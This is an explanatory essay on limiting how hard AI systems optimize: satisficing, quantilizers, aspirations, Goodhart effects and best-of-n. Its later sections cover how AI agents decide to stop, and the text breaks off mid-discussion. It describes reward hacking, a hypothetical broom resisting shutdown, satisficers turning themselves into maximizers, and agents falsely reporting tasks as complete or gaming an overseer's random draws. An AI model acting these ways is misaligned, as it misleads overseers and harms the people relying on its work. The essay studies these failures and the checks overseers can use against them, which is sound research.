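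Another answer is to limit effort instead of results. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater discusses Richard Yetter Chappell's version, which requires people to do at least as much good as they could with a given level of effort. The agent in the complaints example fails because it could have produced a better result with no effort. Slater accepts that the approach avoids some of the standard counterexamples but still finds its verdicts worrying. It might, for instance, excuse people who find it exhausting to refrain from harming others.

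A principal doesn't have to settle the moral question, because two extra instructions deal with most of the practical problem. First, if the delegate already has several sufficient options, it should not take one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Second, it should not leave the principal worse off than if it had done nothing. The overseer can easily check whether the delegate followed the first instruction, but the second is harder to check because it requires estimating what would have happened without the delegate. In the complaints example, the overseer would need to know that new staff were due on Monday.

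### Setting the level and checking it

A delegate on a fixed fee benefits from a low level because it can stop sooner, so the principal should set the level or at least approve it. A record of past searches can show that a level is too low. If an agent uses the level of 0.8 from the earlier example, the first option it sees is good enough one time in five, and the chance of this in ten searches in a row is about one in ten million. An agent that booked the first hotel it looked at for each of the last ten meetings is therefore probably using a much lower level, or not reporting all the hotels it saw.

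A reasonable level can also become outdated. The limit of $180 a night may have been generous when the company set it three years ago, but now only the worst hotels may charge so little. An agent that keeps to the limit will either search for a long time or book a bad hotel that satisfies every written condition. The company can avoid this by giving the level an expiry date, or by having the agent report when fewer than, say, one hotel in twenty qualifies.

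Taking the first sufficient option also gives a lot of influence to whoever decides the order of the options. Simon admitted he couldn't predict which of several winning moves a chess player would choose, because no theory predicted the order in which players examine moves. An agent that starts at the top of a booking site may first see the hotels that paid for their position. It may then book one that is barely good enough and never see better hotels further down the list. The company can have the agent look at hotels in random order, or collect three sufficient offers and take the cheapest. The same problem affects proposals to restrain powerful AI systems by having them satisfice, since a dangerous plan may also be sufficient.

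Combining several criteria into one score can hide a serious failure. Suppose the agent scores each hotel from 0 to 10 on price, location, rooms and access, and accepts any hotel that averages at least 7. A hotel with three perfect scores and no step-free access averages 7.5, so the agent books it and an employee who uses a wheelchair can't get in. Setting a minimum level for each criterion prevents this but makes the search longer. If each of five independent criteria rules out half of the hotels, only one in 32 meets all five, and the agent will need 32 inquiries on average. It is better to set minimum levels only for what the company can't do without, and use the other criteria to choose among the hotels that qualify.

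People may also disagree about which criteria belong on the list. In the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The two managers seemed to agree on the program's purpose but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The public works manager saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation manager saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. They couldn't measure how much either kind of spending contributed to the common goal, so each relied on a narrower standard. Similarly, an overseer from the finance department might approve a cheap hotel that the people running the meeting would have refused, so the overseer and the organizers should both see the list before the search begins.

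After the search, the overseer should compare the chosen option with each level and confirm that the principal approved those levels. The agent should also give the overseer a list of every option it examined, in order, with its reason for each rejection and any change it made to the levels. From this list, the overseer can see whether the agent passed over a better hotel or relaxed a firm requirement. The list won't include hotels the agent never looked at, and an agent could leave out options or invent reasons afterwards.

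To test the list, the overseer can examine, say, ten new options. If the agent used the level of 0.8, only about one of them should be better than the option it accepted. If six are better, the level was probably too low or the agent didn't apply it. Ten extra tries are twice as many as the average search takes, so this check makes sense only for occasional samples or expensive decisions. Deciding how long to keep testing finished work also means weighing the effort of another check against what it might reveal.

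## Limiting how hard a machine pursues its task

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron with water. The broom fills it, keeps fetching water and floods the workshop. AI safety researchers use the scene to explain why a machine may keep working even when its instructions seem to have an obvious end. A human apprentice would stop once the cauldron looked full, because carrying water is tiring, but a program that picks the highest-scoring action keeps going unless somebody builds in a reason to stop.

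Mild optimization means limiting how hard a machine pursues a goal, so that it doesn't seek extreme ways to score slightly better. Most proposals for it describe an idealized agent that considers possible plans, scores them and picks one. Parts of the theory also apply to the agents of 2026, even though they work differently inside, because developers train them on scores and often use scores to choose among their answers.

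### Why the broom keeps pouring

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Task (AI goal)* turns the scene into a decision problem. Mickey gives the broom a utility function U, which assigns a number to every outcome. U is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by a 1 p.m. deadline and 0 otherwise. This goal looks safe because it concerns one cauldron, ends at a fixed time, and scores a flood no higher than a full cauldron.

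But the broom can't be certain of the outcome, so it picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of U weighted by the probability of each outcome. Here that average is simply the probability of success:

E[U] = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full).

When the cauldron looks full, P(full) is high but still below 1. The broom's camera may be faulty, or its memory corrupt. The cauldron might also have a leak, as Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, adds. Suppose the remaining doubt is 1 in 1,000 and every extra bucket halves it. After n extra buckets,

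P(full) = 1 − 0.001 × (1/2)ⁿ.

This number rises with every bucket but never reaches 1. The tenth extra bucket adds only about one in a million, but stopping adds nothing, so the broom keeps fetching water. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because a broom that is off can't top up a leaking cauldron.

One remedy is to penalize the broom for effort. If each bucket subtracts 0.00001 units of utility, the broom stops after six extra buckets, much as a house seller stops looking when another offer would cost more than it is likely to add. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought of. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Mickey's utility function omits many other things he cares about. If the broom could divert a river through the workshop in one step that takes little effort, a penalty per bucket would make diverting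 the river more attractive.

Arbital defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task by this definition. Filling the cauldron is limited in space and time but not in effort, since a slightly better plan that takes more work is always available. Soares warns that even if the top-level goal is a task, a large system can contain subprocesses with open-ended goals, such as using memory as efficiently as possible.

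### Accepting any plan that will probably work

Another remedy keeps the same utility function but lets the broom carry out any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95. This is Simon's satisficing, with the threshold applied to expected utility. A plan with a 96% chance of filling the cauldron is then as acceptable as one with a 99.9999% chance. This removes the endless series of better plans, so Arbital counts the new goal as a task.

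The rule still permits extreme plans. Flooding the workshop fills the cauldron with more than 95% probability, and so might a plan that destroys the world after 1 p.m. The 95% threshold sets a minimum probability of success but doesn't limit effort or damage. The broom's behavior therefore depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. If it first computes the highest-scoring plan and then checks that plan against the threshold, it will act like a maximizer.

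Stuart Armstrong's 2011 blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a further loophole. An agent that maximizes a utility function will generally produce at least as much expected utility as one that only satisfices. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its required level of expected utility, it should also be able to reach that level by turning itself into a maximizer. For a program that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than working out the original plan.

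One reader described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. The agent wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can refuse and take 10 instead. A satisficer accepts the 9 because they are enough, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximizer would take the 10 and therefore expects 9, so the satisficer has to become a maximizer before the toss.

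Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its level has no reason to change. They are right, and the post's title is too strong, but the satisficer also has no reason not to change. A better objection is that the game-show agent's problem comes from judging one move at a time. If it could commit to a whole strategy in advance, it would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong answered that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer. Another reader replied that it does so only when nothing less would reach the level, since some other rule can still pick a mild strategy when several are good enough. This reply seems right, but safety then depends on that other rule, which satisficing doesn't provide.

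Researchers call a design reflectively stable if an agent built that way would not choose to replace it with a different design. Satisficing fails this test because a satisficing agent can accept a maximizing successor as good enough. The same problem can arise when an agent doesn't redesign itself. Suppose a company asks an agent for any delivery schedule that costs less than $5,000 a week, and the easiest way to find one is to write a few lines of code that call an optimization program. The program returns the cheapest possible schedule, which leaves the drivers no time to eat lunch, although a less extreme schedule would have met the request.

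### Picking at random from a trusted range

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that deals with extreme plans more directly. Her quantilizer picks at random from the best of a set of plans that people already trust. The set might be everything a competent person could do about the task, with each plan weighted by how likely that person is to choose it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted range, U(a) its score, and q a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Rank the plans by score and go down from the top until their trusted probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer chooses each plan in this top slice with probability

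Q(a) = D(a)/q,

and never chooses a plan below it. A plan that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. When q = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the trusted people. As q shrinks toward 0, it comes to pick the highest-scoring plan that they might ever choose.

The definition implies that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted range. Now let c(a) be the harm from plan a that the score leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. The expected harm is

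E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted range. The proof works even if nobody knows what c is. Designers can't list every way a plan might do harm, but the bound also covers the ways they missed, as long as trusted people rarely cause that harm either.

Suppose a company scores an agent by how many duplicate customer records it removes, and uses the habits of its data clerks as the trusted range.

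| Plan | Duplicates counted as removed | Clerks | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge everyone with the same surname | 9,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Match names and emails, then phone about doubtful pairs | 3,100 | 4.99% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Match names and either emails or phone numbers | 2,800 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Match names and emails only | 2,400 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Merge only identical records | 1,000 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

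Merging by surname would ruin the database, but it has the highest score, so the maximizer does it every time. A clerk does it once in 10,000 tasks and the quantilizer once in 1,000. If the damage came to $1 million, the expected cost per task would be $100 for a clerk, $1,000 for the quantilizer and $1 million for the maximizer. The quantilizer's expected cost is higher than a clerk's, but it removes an average of 2,956 duplicates, compared with a clerk's 2,166.

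Taylor also showed that no other rule gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer when each plan a's probability is capped at D(a)/q. Under that cap, the expected score is highest when the top-scoring plan gets its full allowance, then the next plan, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

A quantilizer is closely related to the satisficer that examines hotels in random order. Suppose an agent draws plans at random from the trusted range and takes the first that scores at least t. It chooses each sufficient plan in proportion to its trusted probability, so it is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the range that scores at least t. Drawing at random from a trusted source gives the agent a way to choose among plans that are all good enough, which the 0.95 rule lacked.

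High standards also have the same kind of cost. If scores in the trusted range are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its expected harm is k on the same scale, the quantilizer's score minus harm averages at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

When k is 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8. Imitating the range guarantees 0.48, and q = 0.02 guarantees only −0.01. The tradeoff is the same as in the search where each try subtracted 0.02, except that a higher standard here multiplies the harm instead of the number of tries.

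### Where the trust comes from

Taylor's guarantee depends on the trusted range being accurate, and nobody has a full list of what competent people would do and how often. Developers would probably train a model to imitate them, and a quantilizer could then make the imitation's mistakes up to 1/q times as common. If clerks do something disastrous once in a million tasks but the imitation does it once in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do it as often as once in a hundred.

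*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a related method for training chatbots, in which developers reward the model for high scores but penalize it for moving away from an imitation of acceptable behavior. The paper explains why the model can still find strange behavior that scores well but has little real value, even when it moves only a moderate distance from the imitation by the usual statistical measure. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

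A penalty for unusual behavior doesn't provide Taylor's bound either. Carey notes that a system that maximizes a weighted sum of score and imitation may settle on one plan. If trusted people choose that plan once in 10,000 tasks, the system has made it 10,000 times as likely, whatever the weights. The quantilizer avoids this because it chooses at random. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a broader result for penalties on departing from a base policy. For almost any way of measuring the departure, there are cases in which the penalized objective goes up while the true reward falls below the base policy's.

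Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer also depends on the range. In *New paper*, its announcement of Taylor's work, MIRI hoped that handing the job to a maximizer would count as bizarre, so the quantilizer would rarely do it. This is less reassuring now than when Taylor wrote the paper, because office workers in 2026 often pass jobs to AI agents and optimization software, and a range learned from their behavior would include plenty of such delegation.

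Some critics argue that a quantilizer is little better than a maximizer restricted to short plans. Suppose the range contains every plan that a computer could write down, with short plans more likely than long ones. A particular plan of n bits then has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will score at least as well as the best plan of that length. A random list of a few times 2ⁿ plans also almost certainly contains one from the top 2⁻ⁿ, and that plan can be described in about n bits by its position in the list. The two agents can therefore reach similar scores, and a short plan such as "run this program" can do enormous damage.

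This is a good objection to using all possible plans as the range. It is weaker when the range is what careful people do, because a reckless command is improbable there however short it is. The equivalence is also about scores, whereas Taylor's bound is on harm. But the critics are right that picking at random doesn't by itself make a quantilizer safe. At q = 0.000001, a disaster may be a million times as likely as it was among the trusted people.

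### Long tasks multiply the risk

The bound of 1/q applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes ten choices in a row at q = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely. Suppose a harmful sequence has ten steps, none of them unusual by itself, and a trusted person who had come that far would take each next step one time in ten. That person would complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts. If each step is also the highest-scoring one available, the quantilizer always completes the sequence.

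To keep the overall factor at ten, the agent would need a q of about 0.79 at each of the ten steps, so it could reject only the worst 21% of actions. Over 100 steps, it could reject only about 2% at each step. Alternatively, the agent could draw complete plans from the trusted range and quantilize once. It would then have to predict how each plan will turn out before starting, and it could respond to surprises only in ways the chosen plan already contains. This is a serious limitation for agents that may take hundreds of steps to fix one program.

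Separate tasks are less dangerous because their risks add up instead of multiplying, but those risks still matter to a company that delegates often. A machine that causes one disaster in 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 1,000 independent tasks, compared with 10% for clerks who cause one in 10,000.

### When imitating or maximizing works better

Carey asks when a quantilizer gives a better guarantee than imitating people or maximizing the score. He splits a plan's real value into the written score U and an unwritten part I, and assumes that the trusted people do reasonably well on I, averaging at least −k across their plans. Which method has the best guarantee depends on how large the unwritten effects can be.

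| Unwritten effects of a plan | Method with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| No lower limit, but never better than c | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Never worse than −c, but no upper limit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | E_D[U] − k |

The upper limit matters because hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harm in the trusted average. Suppose one clerk in ten phones customers about doubtful records and wins $90 of extra business per task, while the other nine each cause $10 of hidden harm per task. The average unwritten effect is zero, which looks safe. But if phoning lowers the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never phones and causes $10 of harm on every task.

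Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the score was misleading. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. A maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In the second, a hopping robot had to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers for easy points, which the designer didn't want.

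The quantilizers learned from 901 human attempts at the car problem, 3,835 at the hopping problem and 380 games of pinball. They did better than the maximizer in all three. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation with the car and in pinball, and clearly better only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01.

A maximizer with a bad score is easy to beat, so the comparison with imitation is more informative, and those results are poor. The results also don't match the theory well. Pinball was the only environment that satisfied the conditions for the guarantee, but the hopping robot gave the best result. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since a small q leaves the machine with very little trusted behavior to learn from. The top 1% is about 38 recordings for the hopping robot and about four for pinball.

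### Aiming for an amount instead of a maximum

Jobst Heitzig and several collaborators have tried to remove maximization altogether by giving agents aspirations, which are goals such as "make the average total equal 10". Ten thousand liters of water would miss that goal just as badly as none. The basic algorithm for controlling a single quantity has four steps.

1. Work backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest average totals that the agent could reach from each situation.
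2. For each available action, find the reachable average closest to the current aspiration.
3. Pick one action whose average is at or below the aspiration and one whose average is at or above it. Choose between them at random, with odds that make the overall average equal the aspiration.
4. See what happens, set the new aspiration at the same relative position within the new situation's range, and repeat.

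Suppose the broom has time for two trips, can carry either a 3-liter or an 8-liter bucket each time, and must bring a total of 10 liters on average. If it starts with the small bucket, the total will be between 6 and 11 liters. If it starts with the large one, the total will be at least 11. The broom therefore starts with the small bucket and aims for an average of 7 liters on the second trip. It takes the large bucket with probability 0.8 and the small one with probability 0.2, because 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.

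The average is exactly 10 liters, but no single run delivers that amount. The cauldron gets 11 liters in 80% of runs and 6 in the other 20%. A broom that brought 1,000 liters once in a hundred runs and nothing otherwise would also average 10. An aspiration rules out plans whose average is too high or too low, but the agent needs further rules to avoid plans with extreme outcomes that happen to average out to the right amount.

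*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €10. The agent never combines the quantities into one score, so a low price can't make up for missing fruit. Many plans usually satisfy such a request, and Dima and colleagues discuss using that freedom to favor more conservative actions. A maximizer rarely has that freedom, because few plans are exactly the best.

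They prove that the agent will meet any feasible aspiration on average. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite world and never returns to an earlier situation. If an office agent wrongly believes that a command is harmless, the guarantee does not cover the command's effects. Armstrong's loophole also remains partly open. Maximizing the amount of water would miss the target, but a helper could still meet it by taking absurdly extreme measures to make the average exactly 10 liters.

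### Stopping before the score misleads

Maximizing a flawed score does little damage if the flaw is small for every possible plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof. If every plan's score is within ε of its real value, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, because its score may be ε too high and the best plan's score ε too low. But an error that is small for the plans people tested may be much larger for the unusual plans that maximizing finds.

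A developer can optimize the score for a while and then stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is safe for agents that learn from rewards. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The researchers trained agents in small simulated worlds on a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training on the proxy became more intense. They generated the rewards at random, so the percentage doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

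One explanation for why training on a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it is geometric. Each way the agent could behave corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid shape with flat faces, and training on a reward pushes the point in a particular direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, a push toward the proxy increases both at first. Once the point reaches a face, it can only slide along that face, which may keep raising the proxy while lowering the true reward.

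Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within 30° of the proxy. A movement within 60° of the proxy's direction is then at most 90° from the direction of the true reward, so it can't reduce the true reward. Training should therefore end before the next movement would be more than 60° from the proxy's direction. If the developer assumes a larger angle between the two rewards than necessary, training will end too soon and miss some true reward, but if the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. In practice, this angle is hard to estimate without knowing what people want.

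This kind of limit is easier to apply to language models. In a common method called best-of-n, a model writes n answers to the same question and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n drafts, so the chance of getting it is at most n times what it would be with a single draft. The expected harm is therefore also at most n times that of a single draft, which is the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. This makes tests of best-of-n fairly good evidence about quantilizing a model's own answers.

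*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The more drafts the program compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose score is much too high. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and match true quality up to 0.95, but every draft scoring above 0.95 exploits a flaw in the scoring and is worthless. A single draft has an average quality of 0.45. The highest-scoring of four drafts averages 0.62, and the highest-scoring of 50 averages only 0.07.

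Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, as the number of candidate answers (n) increases, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses just once. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the point where it reverses. They also tested picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. Both methods reduced the damage from misleading scores in their experiments. HedgeTune needs true quality ratings for a sample of answers, so someone must still judge some answers by a better standard than the score.

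The problem also appears in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that comparing more candidate actions increasingly favored those whose predicted scores were too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of answers that are unusual for the model that wrote them. This should work if the deduction is small for typical answers and large for those that exploit the scoring, but an excellent, original answer may also look unusual and lose points.

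Some researchers want to limit optimization in general-purpose AI on principle. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can neither express their intentions exactly nor ensure that training produces a model that follows the stated objective, so strong optimization should be expected to lead to misaligned goals. This argument supports having a limit, but the work on angles and turning points shows how much a developer must know to set it correctly.

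### What an overseer can check

An overseer who sees only the finished work can't tell whether a quantilizer chose the plan, since a maximizer might have picked the same one. The agent should therefore record the plans it drew, their scores and the value of q. The overseer should also supply the random numbers, because an agent that generates its own could keep drawing until it got the plan it preferred and report only the last draw.

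Checking the trusted range takes more work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, an overseer would have to find no disasters among about 30,000 randomly drawn plans. Even then, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause a disaster as often as once in 1,000 tasks. The overseer would also have to recognize a disastrous plan before it was carried out, and the plan to keep the newer of two customer records looked sensible until it erased a customer's refusal of advertising.

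An overseer can check the 0.95 rule by comparing the agent's predictions with what happened. If an agent expected at least a 95% chance of success on each of 100 similar tasks, about five failures are tolerable and 15 are a strong sign of overconfidence. An overseer can check an aspiration by averaging the results of many runs, but even if the average is on target, a single run may deliver only 6 liters to someone who needs 10 that day.

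These checks assume that the agent has a score, a range and a value of q that someone can inspect. An agent built on a language model usually has none of these in readable form. Its overseer can still limit its drafts, budget and tools, and prevent it from starting other agents without permission. These limits reduce the damage if the agent goes too far, for example by deleting a folder it was only supposed to tidy. They can also stop the agent too early, because the budget may run out when the cauldron is half full. An agent that stays within all its limits may still misread the water level and wrongly report that the cauldron is full.

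## How AI agents decide to stop, and how often they are wrong

An ordinary computer program runs an AI agent's language model in a loop. The program sends the model the task and a log of everything so far, and the model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The program runs any tool the model requested, adds the result to the log, and sends it all back. An agent merging customer records may repeat this loop hundreds of times. The loop has no built-in end, so the programmer has to choose a signal that stops it.

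### Signals that end a run

Programmers mainly use five signals, and many programs combine several of them.

| Signal | What ends the run | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No tool request | The model replies with text only | The model may be asking a question or describing a problem |
| Agreed phrase | The reply contains a set phrase meaning "done" | The model may forget the phrase or write it too early |
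| Finishing tool | The model calls a tool that exists only to end the run | The model may call it too early |
| Budget | The agent reaches a limit on rounds, time or money | The work may be half finished |
| Program's own check | The program finds that a condition holds, such as no exact duplicates | Someone has to write a check for each task, and it may miss something |

Wang and colleagues examined how 17 widely used frameworks for building agents decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision normally depends on the model's output, whether a phrase, a call to a finishing tool or a reply without a tool request. Three leave the decision to the surrounding program, and CrewAI's documentation was inconclusive. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so 13 in 17 isn't an estimate for all agents. They also read the source code of five products already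 in use, including a home automation system and a coding agent. All five check whether the model has requested a tool.

A reply without a tool request can mean that an agent has finished or that it is stuck. The coding agent OpenHands sets a run's status to "finished" whenever the model replies with text alone, even though it has a separate status for stuck agents. If the model writes "I can't open the orders table" and requests no tool, OpenHands still logs the run as finished.

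The default limit on an agent's rounds is 5 in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 20 in Vercel's toolkit and 500 in OpenHands. An agent may therefore stop early because of a limit its user never chose or saw.

### Whether agents know how far they have got

Most of these programs rely on the model's report that it has finished, so it matters whether models can correctly assess how much of a job is done. Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulated phone company, where agents helped customers with problems such as slow connections. The agents had to end each message to a customer with one of four labels: the agent still needed information, it was ready to act, it had changed something but not finished, or the task was complete.

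To find the true stage, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulation and checked the state of the customer's phone and account. In 20 of the 114 tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a human before the task counted as complete. They determined the correct label before looking at the agent's. The simulation's state didn't show whether the agent still needed information or was ready to act, so they accepted either label for messages before the first change.

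Four of the eleven models that ran all the tasks labeled at most about 10% of their messages, despite the instruction. The other seven labeled at least 93%. The table gives the share of correct labels for five of those seven.

| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
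| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from a second, more lenient reading of their replies. On the first reading, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage because it wrapped every reply in a data format that the researchers' program wasn't written to handle. A company that upgraded its model without changing its program could have the same problem, and the program would then never detect the word it checks for.

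The older models' errors were usually fairly harmless. When the five models that did worst during the work mislabeled that stage, they chose an earlier stage 82% to 90% of the time and marked the task complete only 10% to 18% of the time. A wrong label also didn't always mean bad work, since GPT-5.5 completed one task after mislabeling both of its messages during the work.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. It always recognized unfinished work, but it was often slow to call finished work complete. It never called finished work complete in the 18 cases where it had passed the customer to a human, or in the 42 other cases where the fault was gone but the customer hadn't yet said anything like "it works". It did so in 65 of the remaining 75 cases. It may have taken "complete" to mean that the customer was satisfied, though the researchers identified satisfied customers by a rough keyword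 search and couldn't establish the cause.

Waiting for the customer is sensible in a repair job, and many human technicians do it. Scoring it as an error assumes a definition of completion that the customer might not share. The caution also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 5 correctly labeled only 63.6% of completed phone tasks, but 98.8% in a second experiment with scripted conversations.

That second experiment placed models at fixed points in 12 short jobs, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. Most models again did much better at the end than in the middle, and one Qwen model was right 97.4% of the time at the end and 8.2% before it. But when models failed here, they usually left the label out or called the next tool when they should have reported first, rather than giving a wrong label. Telling them the true stage made little difference, so not knowing the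 stage can't have been the main problem.

### When somebody else has the last step

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent can't finish a job. They stopped the scripted jobs after the first of two steps, for instance when the meeting had been moved but nobody had told the participants. In one version the agent still had the tool for the second step, and in the other the researchers withdrew it and added a note that another system would handle the step. The job was equally unfinished in both versions, but the share of responses that called it complete rose from 6.2% with the tool to 64.4% without it. The share rose for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

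The researchers point out that the agents may have meant that their own part was complete. A follow-up experiment tested the two changes separately, and each increased false reports of completion. Whether an agent means its own part or the whole task, such a report is a problem for a company that passes work from one agent to another. Suppose the agent merging customer records loses access to the order system and reads that the billing software will move the orders. It reports that the task is complete, and the company starts using the table. If the billing software never received the request, nobody moves the orders. The company could reduce this risk by giving agents separate reports for "my part is done" and "the whole task is done".

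Asking an agent again doesn't correct a wrong report of completion. When six models that had made this mistake were asked directly about the current stage, 820 times in all, they answered "complete" every time. Deleting the earlier wrong label from the record before asking made almost no difference. When a model had only forgotten its label, the same question produced the right one 98% of the time.

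The researchers then compared stopping rules on the 12 jobs, with 576 runs per rule. When the program relied on labels, agents completed 40.8% of the jobs. False reports of completion ended 1.6% of the runs, and missing labels ended 22.7%. When the program stopped at any reply without a tool request, agents completed 53.8% of the jobs, but 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have used a tool.

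A program that checked the state of the job directly and sent unfinished agents back to work reached 81.1%. Its message let them use default values for anything the user hadn't specified, as the simulated user's messages did under the other two rules. Without that permission, the program reached only 40.8%. So checking the work independently was useful only when the agent also knew how to handle gaps in its instructions.

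### Finished according to the agent

On longer jobs, agents have more opportunities to stop too early, but they also run out of time more often. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 difficult computer tasks, such as reproducing a scientific result or repairing a robot's mapping software. Most runs had a limit of about 90 minutes. A grading program scored the parts of each task and combined them into a total between 0 and 1, with 0.95 as the pass mark. In 518 of the 660 failed runs analyzed, the agent was still working when time ran out, and in 124 it stopped by itself.

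All 124 agents stopped before reaching the pass mark, but the researchers use the term "false finish" only for the 14 that had scored at least 0.75. These agents had done most of the work and stopped with time left. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Because their scores were so close, they probably missed the same requirement. A careful person might have missed it too, since most of the tests were deliberately hidden from the agents.

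The other 110 are harder to interpret. Runs that Kimi K2.6 ended by itself scored only 0.11 on average, which suggests that it was giving up. An agent that gives up and says so has reported something useful, but the score doesn't distinguish it from an agent that thinks it has finished.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used agents' last messages to separate failures they presented as successes from failures they admitted. The study covers 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with slightly older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of the failures, the agent claimed success, for example by announcing a refund it had never issued. In 753, it admitted the failure or handed over to a human, and the other 361 were ambiguous. A program sorted the messages by their wording, and human readers agreed with it in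 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in phone company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone. Agents may make fewer false claims when they know someone can check, or the customer may point out that the phone still doesn't work. Phone tasks also differ in other ways, so Advani doesn't treat the ability to check as a proven cause.

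When an agent says a task is done, its overseer needs to know how often such claims are false. If all the successful agents also claimed success, Advani's counts imply that about 11% of success claims in airline tasks and 12% in retail tasks were false, compared with 0.4% in phone tasks. The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success also varied by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned at length that an action must have worked without checking.

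### Mistakes, careless claims and falsehoods

A false report of completion can be an honest mistake, a careless claim or a knowing falsehood. Suppose an agent reports that a table has no duplicates left, but 300 remain. If the agent ran a reasonable search that missed them, it made an honest mistake. If it never searched, the claim was careless. If its search found all 300 and the agent still reported none, it knowingly said something false.

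The table has 300 duplicates in all of these cases, so comparing it with the report can't tell them apart. An overseer also has to know what the agent had seen when it made the report. In August 2026, researchers did this for 8,600 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Some sessions came from a public collection and the rest from the researchers' own work.

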